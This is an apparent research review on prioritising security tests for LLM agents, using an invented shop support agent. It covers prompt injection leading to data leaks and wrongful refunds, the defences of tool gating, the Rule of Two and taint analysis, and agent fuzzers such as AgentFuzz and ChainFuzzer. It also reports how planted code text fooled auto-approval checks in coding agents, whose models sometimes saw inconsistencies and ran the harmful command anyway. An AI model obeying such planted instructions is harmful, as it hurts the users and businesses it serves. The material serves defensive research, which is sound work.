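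$$\mathrm{WAS}(V_t)=\sum_{i\in V_t} r(\rho_i),\qquad r(\text{low})=0,\quad r(\text{medium})=1,\quad r(\text{high})=4.$$

Suppose a customer writes to the shop about a broken kettle. Sending an email requires a confirmed recipient, issuing a refund requires approval from the order system, and saving a note requires a staff member's approval. With all four tools visible, the weighted total is 9: 0 for search, 1 for notes, and 4 each for email and refunds.

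| Situation | Risky tools visible | Of these, unauthorised | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools visible, nothing authorised | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| All tools visible, recipient confirmed | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| All tools visible, recipient confirmed and refund approved | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Unauthorised tools hidden, recipient confirmed | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Unauthorised tools hidden, recipient confirmed and refund approved | 2 | 0 | 8 |

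Iyer and Babu propose a defence called risk-aware causal gating, which centres on hiding unauthorised tools from the agent. It also hides tools that the next step of the task doesn't need. They tested it on their own benchmark of 100 tools, 26 of them medium or high risk, with 240 attacks that told the agent to use a high-risk tool. A simulated agent that obeys every planted instruction it can carry out made the harmful call in all 240 attacks when it could see every tool. The rate fell to 25% when the software showed only the tools needed next but ignored risk, and to zero with gating. The researchers repeated the last two tests with seven commercial and open models and got the same rates.

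The zero is unsurprising, because an agent can't call a tool that the software has removed. We also learn little about the models from the 25%. It is the same for all seven models and, as Iyer and Babu acknowledge, equals the share of tasks (20 of 80) that they built with a tempting dangerous shortcut.

In a further test, the researchers let the planted text set the authorisation fact, and the success rate of attacks on the gated agent returned to 25%. The protection therefore depends on who can get a recipient recorded as confirmed or a refund as approved. A stranger can't easily change the fact if the shop's mail system sets it from its own records, but if the model sets it after reading the email, an attacker might change it with false records like those Choi and colleagues planted. Gating also doesn't prevent a wrong amount in a refund that the order system has properly approved.

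The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. Iyer and Babu say that 4 is the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count more than two medium-risk ones, but 3 would do that too. The choice hardly affects their defence, which has another setting that can compensate. But it can affect a comparison between agents, so only large differences in the weighted total mean much. For example, an agent with five medium-risk tools scores 5 and one with a single high-risk tool scores 4, but the order would reverse if high-risk tools counted 6.

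The zero for searching customer records is a more serious problem for the reviewer. If the shop removed the search tool, the weighted total would stay at 9, even though the agent could no longer look up customer records and email them to a stranger. Iyer and Babu note that a tool can be harmless by itself but dangerous in a sequence, and that their risk levels don't capture this.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

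*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to content the attacker can write, and a way to communicate with the outside. A support agent meets all three conditions, even though reading a customer's record and sending an email are both routine tasks for it.

A single tool can supply more than one of them. A tool that reads a mailbox gives access to private data and also exposes the agent to text from strangers. Willison describes a GitHub tool server that combined all three, because it could read public reports from anyone, open private code and publish changes. The means of sending data out can also be easy to overlook. A tool that requests a web address or loads an image can send data in the request, and so can a link that a user clicks. The support agent reads public web pages,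 so a reviewer should find out whether it can choose the addresses itself. If it can, it could still send data out after the email tool was removed.

Willison doubts that products that try to detect malicious text can solve the problem, since an attacker can keep trying until something gets past a filter that stops 95% of attacks. He recommends removing one of the three abilities, and argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict. He points to Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026. It uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgement to limit the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Planted text can still enter the conversation and make an answer wrong.

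Which tool the shop should restrict depends on where the attacker's text enters. Suppose the email tool can only reply to the customer who wrote. If the planted text is on a web page, any stolen record goes to that customer, which is a privacy breach but gives the attacker nothing. If the attacker is the customer, the attacker receives the record, so the shop has to limit the search tool to the sender's own record. A reviewer who tested the reply-only rule only with a malicious web page would wrongly conclude that it works.

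#### Tracing the route of a leak

Toxic flow analysis looks for sequences of actions that lead from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a point where the data can leave (Snyk, *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*). Each tool in the sequence may be working as its developer intended. Invariant Labs (2025), a research division of the security company Snyk, announced the method in July 2025 and added a preview to its scanner for MCP tools. Snyk's *Agent Scan* tool now looks for toxic flows, along with prompt injection and tool poisoning.

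Thoughtworks, an outside consultancy, calls toxic flow analysis a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths in agents, but rates it "Assess", its label for techniques worth exploring (*Toxic flow analysis for AI*, 2026). The rating doesn't measure how many real leaks the method finds or how many false alarms it raises.

Considering the order of the support agent's tool calls narrows the search from 504 possible paths, each with up to three calls, to 66. In those 66, the agent searches the customer records and later sends an email, so they are the candidates for a leak by email. Reviewers then need program analysis, followed by tests, to find out whether planted text could steer the agent along these paths.

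Another 252 paths include a refund without that sequence of search and email. The shortest path to the shop's money is one of them. In it, someone emails the agent and persuades it to issue a refund that the rules forbid. No private data leaves the shop, so neither the trifecta nor Snyk's definition of a toxic flow covers this path. A reviewer who used only these two methods might never test the refunds.

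#### Answers that leak only in combination

Data can also leak through repeated use of one tool, without any message to an outsider. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North. The database rules allow both questions, but only one taxpayer lives in North, so the difference between the two answers is that person's tax.

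The researchers tried 25 attacks in which the user asked such a series of questions. Between 8% and 44% succeeded on four open-source agents, 12% on Google's BigQuery agent and none on Databricks Genie. When the attacker instead gave the agent a single broad goal and let it choose the questions, the rates were 20% to 40% on the open-source agents, 12% on BigQuery and 4% on Databricks. With 25 attempts each, 12% is only three successes, so the commercial figures are rough. They still show that a reviewer can't clear a search tool by checking that each individual query is allowed.

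### Meta's Rule of Two and the refund problem

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's trifecta but covers more kinds of harm. It names three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these three in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve the agent's actions. The important addition is "change state", which covers refunds, deletions and other actions that don't leak data.

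In Meta's example, an email assistant receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's private mail. Its developers could let it read only mail from trusted senders (removing A), cut it off from sensitive data (removing B), or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (removing C). The shop has fewer options for its support agent, because a public help desk can't refuse mail from strangers and an agent without access to records or payments can't handle refunds. The shop would have to limit what the agent can send and have someone approve refunds.

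Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because his own trifecta covers only data theft, but he objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe". He argued that this pair can do harm even when the agent has no access to private systems or sensitive data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

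The definition of [B] can change how a reviewer classifies the shop's agent. If the shop removed the agent's access to customer records but left the refund tool, a reviewer who takes [B] to mean private data would find only [A] and [C] and place the agent in the lower-risk group. Under Ayzenberg's reading, the payment system is itself sensitive, so the agent would still have all three properties and need supervision. His reading gives the right answer here, but the reviewer must still decide which systems are sensitive, and the rule gives no criteria for that.

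The rule applies within a session, and Meta treats a fresh context as a new session. But if the support agent has saved a note from an attacker's email to memory, a later session still contains untrustworthy input, even though it looks free of it.

The rule is also meant for designing agents, so it helps less with choosing tests. It classifies the whole support agent as needing supervision without indicating which of the 504 paths to test first. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and deliberately excludes some harms, including an agent's own mistakes and false information in its answers. The rule would not cover a planted web page that makes the agent quote the wrong return deadline, though that could cost a customer money.

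### How far the damage spreads

A reviewer can also rank harms by how far they spread. Wang and colleagues use a five-level scale, called blast radius, for attacks that make an agent act without authority. They give each attack the highest level that any of its unauthorised effects reaches.

| Level | How far the effect reaches | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| BR0 | Nowhere, because something blocked the attack | The agent ignores the planted text |
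| BR1 | The current response only | One wrong action, after which the agent carries on as normal |
| BR2 | The rest of the session | The attacker's text changes the agent's plan for later turns |
| BR3 | The sandbox or container in which the agent runs | The agent changes files inside its container |
| BR4 | The host machine, the network or files outside the agent's workspace | The agent sets up a task on the host that keeps running |

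The levels are ordered, but the distances between them have no meaning, so a reviewer shouldn't average them or treat BR4 as twice as bad as BR2.

The researchers ran 150 such attacks on each of the four open-source agents. Between 59% and 77% had no effect, depending on the agent. DB-GPT runs its code in a sandbox, and 11.3% of the attacks on it reached the container but none reached the host. On the other three agents, between 2.7% and 9.3% of attacks reached the host. DataInterpreter had the highest rate, 9.3%, but it also blocked 76% of attacks, more than DB-GPT did. Wang and colleagues attribute the high block rate to the agent's limitations, because it often failed to connect to the database and the attacks never started. A reviewer who compared only success rates would have rated DataInterpreter one of the safer agents and missed the most damaging results in the study.

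The scale suits agents that run code, where escaping from a container is the main worry, but it fits the shop less well. A wrongful refund of €2,000 would probably be BR1, because it changes neither the agent's later behaviour nor the machine it runs on. A planted instruction to end every reply in the conversation with a joke would be BR2, though the shop would certainly consider the refund worse. The levels also don't distinguish a change that lasts for one session from a memory note that affects conversations for months. Reviewers therefore have to record how much harm an effect does and how long it lasts, as well as how far it reaches.

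### Why approval doesn't take a path off the list

Many agents ask for approval before a risky action. When a model gives that approval automatically, the path may still be unsafe, because the text that misled the agent can also mislead the model judging the action.

Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Both agents were in modes that run commands without asking the user if an automatic check classifies them as safe. When the agents reviewed a stranger's code for security problems, text planted in the code led the check to classify a harmful action as routine, and the agents ran it on the user's machine. The attack worked with several current models, including Claude Sonnet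 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, whom the magazine asked for comment, said that more advanced models sometimes noticed inconsistencies in the attack and carried it out anyway. He attributed the weakness to giving one process untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only an automatic classifier as protection, and he didn't accept that such agents are useless for security work. The combination he described is close to the one the Rule of Two warns against.

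Willison reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had published much better results for its automatic mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models, including Sonnet 5. The test used the versions available on 17 July, nine days after AI Now published its report. Either the scenarios contained nothing like AI Now's attack, or Anthropic had changed something in between. If repeated attempts at one scenario tend to fail together, the results are closer to 72 independent tests than to 720, and attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios at the 95% confidence level. Willison asked for more independent confirmation.

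Replacing the automatic check with a person may not be an improvement. In another study from the same announcement, Anthropic had 1,053 paid developers work with a coding agent and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. The company says its automatic mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. The comparison probably makes the automatic check look better than it is, since the commands were openly dangerous and a real attacker would disguise them, as AI Now did. But the developers' refusal rate is still low, and it fits Meta's warning that users may confirm a request without reading it.

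The shop's staff might do better with refunds than developers did with commands, because a refund request is short and the staff know the rules. The reviewer can check by adding a few wrongful refund requests to the staff's queue and counting how many they reject. Until then, an approval step justifies moving a path down the list of tests but not removing it. A spending limit in the payment system justifies moving it further down, because no email can raise the limit, however it is worded.

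## Can analysis show that an input reaches a dangerous tool call?

Program analysis can show that an input reaches a dangerous tool call through the ordinary code around a model. An analyser reads source code without running it and traces a value from where it enters the program to the operation that uses it. When the value passes through a language model, the analyser has no code to trace, so it can only estimate whether the input reaches the tool call.

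### Tracing a value through ordinary code

Program analysts call the method taint analysis. They mark the values an outsider can influence as tainted, and the analyser marks everything computed from those values as tainted too. If a tainted value arrives at a sensitive operation, the analyser reports the path. Suppose an outsider can influence the amount in these three versions of a refund function:

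```python
def refund_a(amount):
    pay(amount)

def refund_b(amount):
    amount = 10
    pay(amount)

def refund_c(amount):
    if amount <= 50:
        pay(amount)
```

All three contain the same payment. In the first, the tainted amount reaches the payment. In the second, the program overwrites the amount with a fixed 10, so the outsider no longer influences what the shop pays. In the third, the tainted amount reaches the payment, but only up to 50. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, makes the same comparison with three tools that run a command, and points out that searching only for dangerous operations can't distinguish them.

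A reviewer who has read this code would know, without running the model, to start with the first version, try a few amounts around the limit in the third, and skip testing the amount in the second.

### The gap at the model call

In an agent, the outsider's text usually goes through the model first:

```python
email = read_email()
answer = model("Decide on a refund for this email: " + email)
pay(answer["amount"])
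```

An analyser can follow the email into the prompt and the model's answer into the payment. To connect the two, it needs a dataflow summary, which is a description of which function inputs can affect the output. An analyst can work that out for an ordinary function by reading its code, but this program has no code that shows how the prompt affects the answer. The model might copy an amount from the email, calculate one from the order, or ignore the email.

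Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write the call as

$$o=M(T[p_1,\ldots,p_n]),$$

where *T* is the fixed wording of the prompt, *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub> are the values the program inserts into it (placeholders), *M* is the model and *o* is its output. The missing summary would state, for each placeholder, whether it influences *o*.

Without that summary, an analyser can treat all model outputs as clean or all as tainted. Xu and colleagues report that two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, never treat a model's output as a source of tainted data, so they miss every attack that passes through the model. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announces a check for injection into system prompts, but judging by its name, that check concerns a model's input rather than its output.

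*Agent Audit* (2026), a scanner for agent programs, marks model outputs as tainted and tries to limit false alarms with confidence scores. A finding inside a tool function starts at 0.90 and one in an ordinary function at 0.55. If the code checks or cleans the value first, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20, so a checked finding in a tool drops to 0.18. Reviewers can use the scores to roughly rank findings, but even a weak check can lower a score. For example, one check that lowers it only confirms that a value has the right type, so it would accept both a €20 refund and a €2,000 one.

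Systems that track data while an agent runs face the same choice. *SPA* takes the cautious option, in which a model's output inherits the restrictions on everything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that this caution is currently necessary because nobody has solved how to track labels through a model. The caution leads to label creep, where after a few steps almost every value is labeled as restricted and the labels no longer help anyone decide what to block or test.

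*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated agent systems of different sizes and layouts. Layout and tool allocation strongly affected how far the labels spread, but good design couldn't fully prevent the loss of usefulness. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs a model actually used. On an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the surplus labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes.

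### Sorting what models do with inserted text

Xu and colleagues also look for something between "all" and "none". Their method, PRISM, sorts the ways a model can treat inserted text into categories and assigns each category a yes or a no. They started with open-source Python programs that call a model. An analysis agent found each call, guessed a plausible value for each placeholder from the surrounding code, ran the prompt and recorded the output. This produced 8,119 placeholder-output pairs.

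The first thing PRISM looks at is how much of the inserted text survives. The examples in the table come from the invented shop.

| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | The wording | The reply repeats the customer's phrase "leaks at the base" |
| L3 | The meaning, in other words | The reply mentions "water escaping from the bottom" |
| L2 | A shortened version | A one-line summary of a long complaint |
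| L1 | A single signal | "Refund: yes" |
| L0 | Nothing | The reply shows no trace of the email |

The second is the form of the output, which can be prose, structured data, or something a machine can execute, such as code or a database query. The form matters because a program may run a command the model writes, but the same words would have no effect in a summary.

These two dimensions gave the researchers 15 labels, and a check of 200 random pairs added ten more. The 25 labels include "Fragment Copy", "Translation", "Binary Decision" and "Code Snippet", and most placeholders receive more than one. Three models from different companies labelled every pair and could revise their labels after seeing the others' reasons. PRISM kept the labels that at least two models supported. The models' agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.72 on a sample that two of the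 researchers also labelled.

Four of the labels mean that the inserted text didn't come through: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability to use it, or refused. If 𝒩 is the set of these four and ℒ(*p*) is the set of labels on placeholder *p*, then

$$\mathrm{reach}(p)\iff \mathcal{L}(p)\not\subseteq\mathcal{N}.$$

A placeholder is reachable if any of its labels is outside the four. The output is tainted if any reachable placeholder is tainted.

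The rule is cautious. It counts text as reachable even if the text fits no category, only steers the model towards a topic, or is just a yes or no. That last case is right for the shop, where a single "yes" can trigger a refund.

### How much do the labels help?

The researchers tested PRISM on 353 pairs of a placeholder and a dangerous operation from 62 of the program files. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the placeholder could influence the operation, and the majority answered yes for 110 pairs and no for 243. PRISM first applied its rule. For each pair that passed, a language model then read the program's code to judge whether the output could reach the operation.

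Two measures describe the result. Precision is the share of reported flows that are real, and recall is the share of real flows that the method reports. F1 combines them into one number that is high only when both are high:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The last two columns of the table follow from the published percentages.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flows reported | Real flows missed |
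|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every output as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% | 353 | 0 |
| Ask a model directly (best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% | 129 | 35 |
| PRISM (best of four) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% | 142 | 7 |

A reviewer using PRISM would investigate 142 combinations instead of 353, but would miss seven real ones. F1 weights missed flows and false alarms equally, though a reviewer may not. For a small program, treating everything as tainted might still be better if a missed flow could empty the shop's account and a false alarm would only waste an afternoon.

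The 25 labels probably explain little of this improvement. PRISM rejected 211 of the 353 combinations, but in the full set of 8,119 pairs, only 7.0% of placeholders had no label outside the four. If the share was similar in the test, the rule rejected about 25 combinations, and the model that read the code rejected the other 186 or so. Xu and colleagues don't report how that second step performs alone. In a separate experiment, they used the labels to remove irrelevant code from an analysis of 295 files, but the rule removed nothing from 263 of them.

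There are also reasons to doubt the exact score. In its discussion of errors, the paper reports 17 missed flows and 17 false alarms, but its percentages imply 7 and 39. The labels are also based on what a model did with a plausible, harmless value. A delivery note that an attacker wrote for the model may influence it even if an ordinary note doesn't.

The success rates of individual labels are more useful for ranking model calls. When the model's output included program code, 52 of 61 combinations (85%) were real flows, as were seven of eight when it included shell commands. The rate was only 27% when the model copied a fragment of the inserted text word for word, and none of the 11 combinations labeled as summaries were real flows. A reviewer with many model calls to choose from should therefore start with those whose output the program executes, even if that output contains little of the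 attacker's wording.

#### Six known vulnerabilities

Xu and colleagues also tried PRISM on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They went through its closed prompt-injection reports and found six vulnerabilities they could still reproduce on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each, they tested the code before and after the developers' fix. PRISM classified all 12 versions correctly. A model asked directly missed two of the vulnerable versions and raised one false alarm.

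Detecting all six vulnerabilities is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a method that misses up to 39% of such vulnerabilities. The test was also easier than finding an unknown vulnerability. The researchers already had a working attack for each case, and the labels recorded that the model used the attacker's text before the fix and ignored or refused it afterwards, which a reviewer would know only after running the attack.

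### Scanning whole agents

In a real agent, an analyser must first find the tools, which developers often register through a framework in ways that don't look like ordinary function calls. *AgentFlow* (2026), which maps the parts of an agent program and the links between them, found a median of 28 links per project, compared with two and zero for two simpler open-source scanners. These figures count reported links, some of which may be wrong.

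Cui's AgentSecGraph, described in a preprint that is not yet peer-reviewed, collects evidence about each sensitive operation in an agent's code. It searches the code for listed types of operation, such as running a command or writing a file. For each match, it traces backwards to see whether the value the operation uses could have come from an outside source or from an argument that the model fills in. It also looks for guards, such as an allowlist or a restriction on file paths. It labels its results "may depend on" and "may guard" because they don't prove that an attacker can reach the operation or that a guard works.

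Cui ran it on 67 open-source agent projects with 37,542 source files. In 51 minutes on a laptop, it found 23,866 candidate operations. It found evidence that 41.15% of them depended on an input, and evidence of a possible guard for 12.88%. A reviewer who kept only the operations that showed evidence of depending on an input would still have 9,821, or about 147 per project.

The rates differ greatly by type of operation:

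| Operation | Candidates | Evidence of dependence | Evidence of a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing files | 5,013 | 84.1% | 12.6% |
| Sending messages or email | 164 | 42.7% | 19.5% |
| Running commands | 2,722 | 34.3% | 11.6% |
| Calling external tools | 5,344 | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Accessing databases | 1,304 | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| Controlling a browser | 588 | 1.9% | 2.2% |

The 1.9% for browser control more likely reflects the limits of the analyser than a lack of risk. An agent that operates a browser reads web pages and acts on what it finds there, so outside text probably influences it all the time. But the analyser traces values only locally in Python and less thoroughly in TypeScript and JavaScript, and Cui warns against reading the rates as levels of risk. The analyser also found no explicit evidence of privileges in any of the projects, so a reviewer who wants to know whether a search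 tool uses a shop-wide login still has to look at the configuration.

#### One vulnerability among 22 cases

Cui then reproduced 22 of the behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, and another awaits further checks and disclosure to the developers. There were no grounds to classify the other 20 as vulnerabilities, because of the protections or the conditions of use.

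The cases aren't a random sample of the 23,866 flagged operations, so one in 22, or 4.5%, can't be read as a success rate. A panel of five models helped prioritise the candidates, and only reproducible cases were included. This selection could have raised or lowered the share of vulnerabilities. Measuring precision would require a random sample of the flagged operations with a verdict on every one, including those that were hard to reproduce, so Cui doesn't report it. A separate list of 344 operations might have been used to measure how many the analyser finds, but reviewers haven't finished judging them, so Cui gives no figure for that either.

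The 20 guarded cases are further evidence that a connection between an input and a sensitive operation doesn't establish a vulnerability.

In another small comparison, on nine cases that Cui set aside, AgentSecGraph kept 41 of 45 relevant facts about the operations. All four missing facts were confirmations that an operation had no guard. The analyser can record a guard it has found, but it cannot record that someone looked and found none. An empty entry might therefore mean that the operation is unprotected or that the analyser overlooked a guard, and a reviewer has to read the code to find out which.

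### Influence that leaves no copied text

Suppose the support agent reads a web page claiming that all kettles of a certain brand now qualify for automatic refunds. It then refunds a customer's kettle, using the order number and price from the shop's records. The agent wouldn't have made the refund call without the web page, but nothing from the page appears in the call. An analyser that looks for copied text would miss the connection.

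Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, define this kind of influence by comparing two runs. Let Π be the original run and Π′ the same run with the outside text replaced by something neutral. If the outside text isn't recognisable in the arguments of tool call *j*, it has still influenced the call when

$$\text{tool}_j\notin\Pi'\quad\text{or}\quad \text{args}_j^{\Pi'}\neq\text{args}_j^{\Pi}.$$

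That is, without the text the agent would have skipped the call or made it with different arguments.

The program NeuroTaint analyzes traces of completed runs instead of source code. It records where each piece of outside text entered and keeps that record when the agent saves the text to memory. At each sensitive tool call, it first checks for exact copies of the outside text, partial copies and text with a similar meaning. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the outside text had been neutral. NeuroTaint doesn't run the agent again to check, so the model's answer is untested.

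#### Testing it on 400 scenarios

To test NeuroTaint, the researchers built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from an outside source is meant to reach or influence a sensitive operation. The other half include both a source and an operation, but the two should have no connection. The researchers ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini five times in each scenario and counted a flow as detected if NeuroTaint reported it in at least three runs. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, an earlier system that mainly checks whether a path exists between a labelled source and a labelled operation.

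| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Recall | 93.5% | 54.0% |
| F1 | 92.8% | 52.2% |
| Detected when influence left no copied text (40 scenarios) | 37 | 17 |
| Detected across sessions or between agents (30 scenarios) | 28 | 5 |

FIDES is a weak baseline here. Half the scenarios contain a real flow, so a program that reported a flow in every scenario would have an F1 of 66.7%, higher than FIDES's. FIDES reported nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a setup problem than a fair test of the method. But NeuroTaint's 37 out of 40 on the hardest kind of influence is a good result regardless of the comparison.

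NeuroTaint's reported precision may be inflated. Cai and colleagues give 0.60 as the usual threshold for similar meaning, but 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If this means that scenarios without a flow got the stricter threshold, the choice of threshold depended on the right answer, and a reviewer who didn't already know that answer would see more false alarms.

NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow in all 14 scenarios where the outside text and the tool call were merely about the same topic, but in only two of the other 186 scenarios without a flow. Same-topic scenarios are rare in TaintBench but would be routine in the shop's support logs, because an email about a refund and the refund itself are always about the same topic.

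A strong model might help by reviewing what the analysis flags. Claude Opus 4.6 decided which actions to block in the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged. It cleared all 16 false alarms but also let through eight real flows. Its instructions were written for this benchmark, so it might do worse on a real agent's traces.

When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. Some of the flows counted as missed may not have happened, because TaintBench labels each scenario by what is supposed to happen. If a stronger model ignores the planted text, the scenario still counts as a missed flow. A reviewer therefore can't use the recall figures to compare how well NeuroTaint works with different models.

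### Moving paths up and down the list

Most static evidence justifies changing a path's position in the order of tests, and very little of it justifies removing the path.

| What the analyser finds | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary code replaces the outsider's value with a fixed or trusted one | Runs one test to confirm it, then drops tests of that value |
| A program executes what the model writes | Moves the path up |
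| A guard on the path | Keeps the path and aims a few tests at the guard's limits |
| No connection, for an operation the analyser follows well | Moves the path down |
| No connection, for an operation it follows badly, such as browser control | Leaves the path where it is |

Analysing the model call would hardly shorten the list for the support agent, because one model reads the emails, web pages and records and fills in the arguments for all four tools. Under the cautious rule, all 66 candidate paths for a leak by email stay on the list. PRISM would probably remove few of them, since 93% of placeholders get through under its rule. Xu and colleagues also leave programs that chain several model calls, as an agent does, to future work.

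The tools' code is a better place to look. A reviewer can check in a few minutes whether the email tool takes the recipient's address from the model or from the support ticket. If it comes from the ticket, and nothing the model writes can change the ticket, text planted on a web page can't affect who receives the email. That finding changes the priority of many of the 66 paths.

A reviewer can't tell from source code how often an attack will succeed. Sakib and colleagues found that the same planted text misled some models far more often than others, but an analyser that used only the code would have given the same result for all the agents running them.

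## Do tests aimed at traced paths find real vulnerabilities?

Tests aimed at traced paths have found hundreds of vulnerabilities in open-source agents and tools. It is less clear how much of this success comes from choosing the right paths, because the researchers also improved the attacks they ran on those paths, and none compared their choice of targets with an expert's.

### Fuzzing a program and fuzzing an agent

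A fuzzer tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs. It starts with a few valid inputs, called seeds, and makes small changes to them. When a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it again. To test an image viewer, for example, it might flip single bits in a picture file until one version makes the viewer crash. In directed fuzzing, the tester picks a suspicious place in the code. The fuzzer measures how close each run comes to that place and spends most of its time on the inputs that come closest.

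Much of this stops working when the target is an agent. Flipping bits in an email produces gibberish, so the fuzzer has to change the email's meaning instead. The suspicious code runs only if the model calls the right tool, and a small change in wording can affect whether it does. A successful attack also rarely causes a crash, because the program processes a wrongful refund like any other. The fuzzer therefore needs a separate check, called an oracle, to detect the harmful effect.

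In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AgentFuzz, a directed fuzzer for agents. It lists the sensitive operations in an agent's code and traces backwards through the functions that lead to each one. Developers usually name functions after what they do, so a model can use the names to write requests that should make the agent call those functions. AgentFuzz sends the requests, scores each run and rewrites the most promising requests, either to steer the agent towards the right tool or to change the value that the tool receives.

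With the researchers' settings, the score of a request is

$$F=0.5\,S+\frac{0.5}{x}-P.$$

*S* is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions the agent called match the target in meaning. *x* is the number of steps in the code between the target and the nearest function the run reached. *P* is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or the same route, which stops it from getting stuck.

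Distance in the code, the usual guide in directed fuzzing, helped very little. AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities with the full score, 27 when it ranked requests without *S*, and 26 when it picked them at random. One reason distance helped so little is that agent programs often look up a tool by name while they run, so an analyser can't trace the connection or measure its distance.

The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, spending five minutes on each of 828 sensitive operations. They found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents and could exploit every vulnerability. The search took 69 hours, or about two hours per vulnerability. At least 23 of the vulnerabilities have received CVE numbers, the identifiers in a public catalogue of known security flaws. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes another fuzzer of this kind, which looks for ways to make an agent exhaust its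 resources. It found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

Liu and colleagues compared AgentFuzz with LLMSmith, an earlier program that traces calls through the source code. LLMSmith reported 342 suspicious call chains, of which only 10 were real vulnerabilities, and AgentFuzz had found all 10. LLMSmith also missed 25 known vulnerabilities, 16 of them because its list of operations to look for had too few types. A reviewer who traces every path will also miss a vulnerability if the operation at its end isn't on the list. Static tracing can do better than LLMSmith did. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 75 repositories, and developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities.

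AgentFuzz misses some vulnerabilities too. The researchers inspected 83 of the operations it had judged safe and found one vulnerable. At that rate, there would be about ten more among all the operations it cleared, but the sample is so small that the number could be anywhere from almost none to about fifty. In the case it missed, the agent stored the attacker's text and used it in a later exchange. The support agent's memory notes create the same kind of path.

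### Making an agent follow a chain of tools

ChainFuzzer, which Wu and colleagues published in March 2026, looks for vulnerabilities that appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence. In their example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they let a stranger's file run on the user's machine.

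ChainFuzzer traces chains of tool calls backwards from the last tool. It first finds tools that run commands or code, send network requests, query databases or fill in templates, and keeps only those whose inputs can influence the operation. This left 199 of the 998 tools in 20 applications. It then looks for tools that could feed these, either by returning a value that the next tool accepts or by saving something that it reads. A model discards chains that no realistic task would need.

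ChainFuzzer narrows the search a great deal. An agent with 50 tools can make 127,550 different sequences of up to three calls, whereas ChainFuzzer kept an average of 119 chains per application. The researchers checked 200 of the chains by hand and found every link correct in 183. They didn't measure how many dangerous chains the search missed.

Next, ChainFuzzer has to get the agent to follow each chain. It writes a step-by-step request, runs it and compares the trace with the intended chain. If the two differ, a model identifies the cause, such as a skipped step or a tool that needed a file no earlier tool had created. ChainFuzzer then changes only the part of the request that caused the problem and tries again, until the agent follows the chain five times in a row or the budget runs out. On the 200 sampled chains, the share of runs that followed the whole chain rose from 27.05% with the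 first request to 95.45% with the repaired one.

Finally, ChainFuzzer puts attack text into the user's request or into content that a tool reads, and checks whether the text affects the sensitive operation. If the model refuses or alters the text, ChainFuzzer tries other versions. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities across 19 of the 20 applications, and testing each tool separately would have missed 302 of them.

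On average, each confirmed vulnerability took about 11 minutes, 650 tool calls and 330,000 tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge). That is affordable for a company testing its own product. Finding the first vulnerability in an application took only 19 minutes on average.

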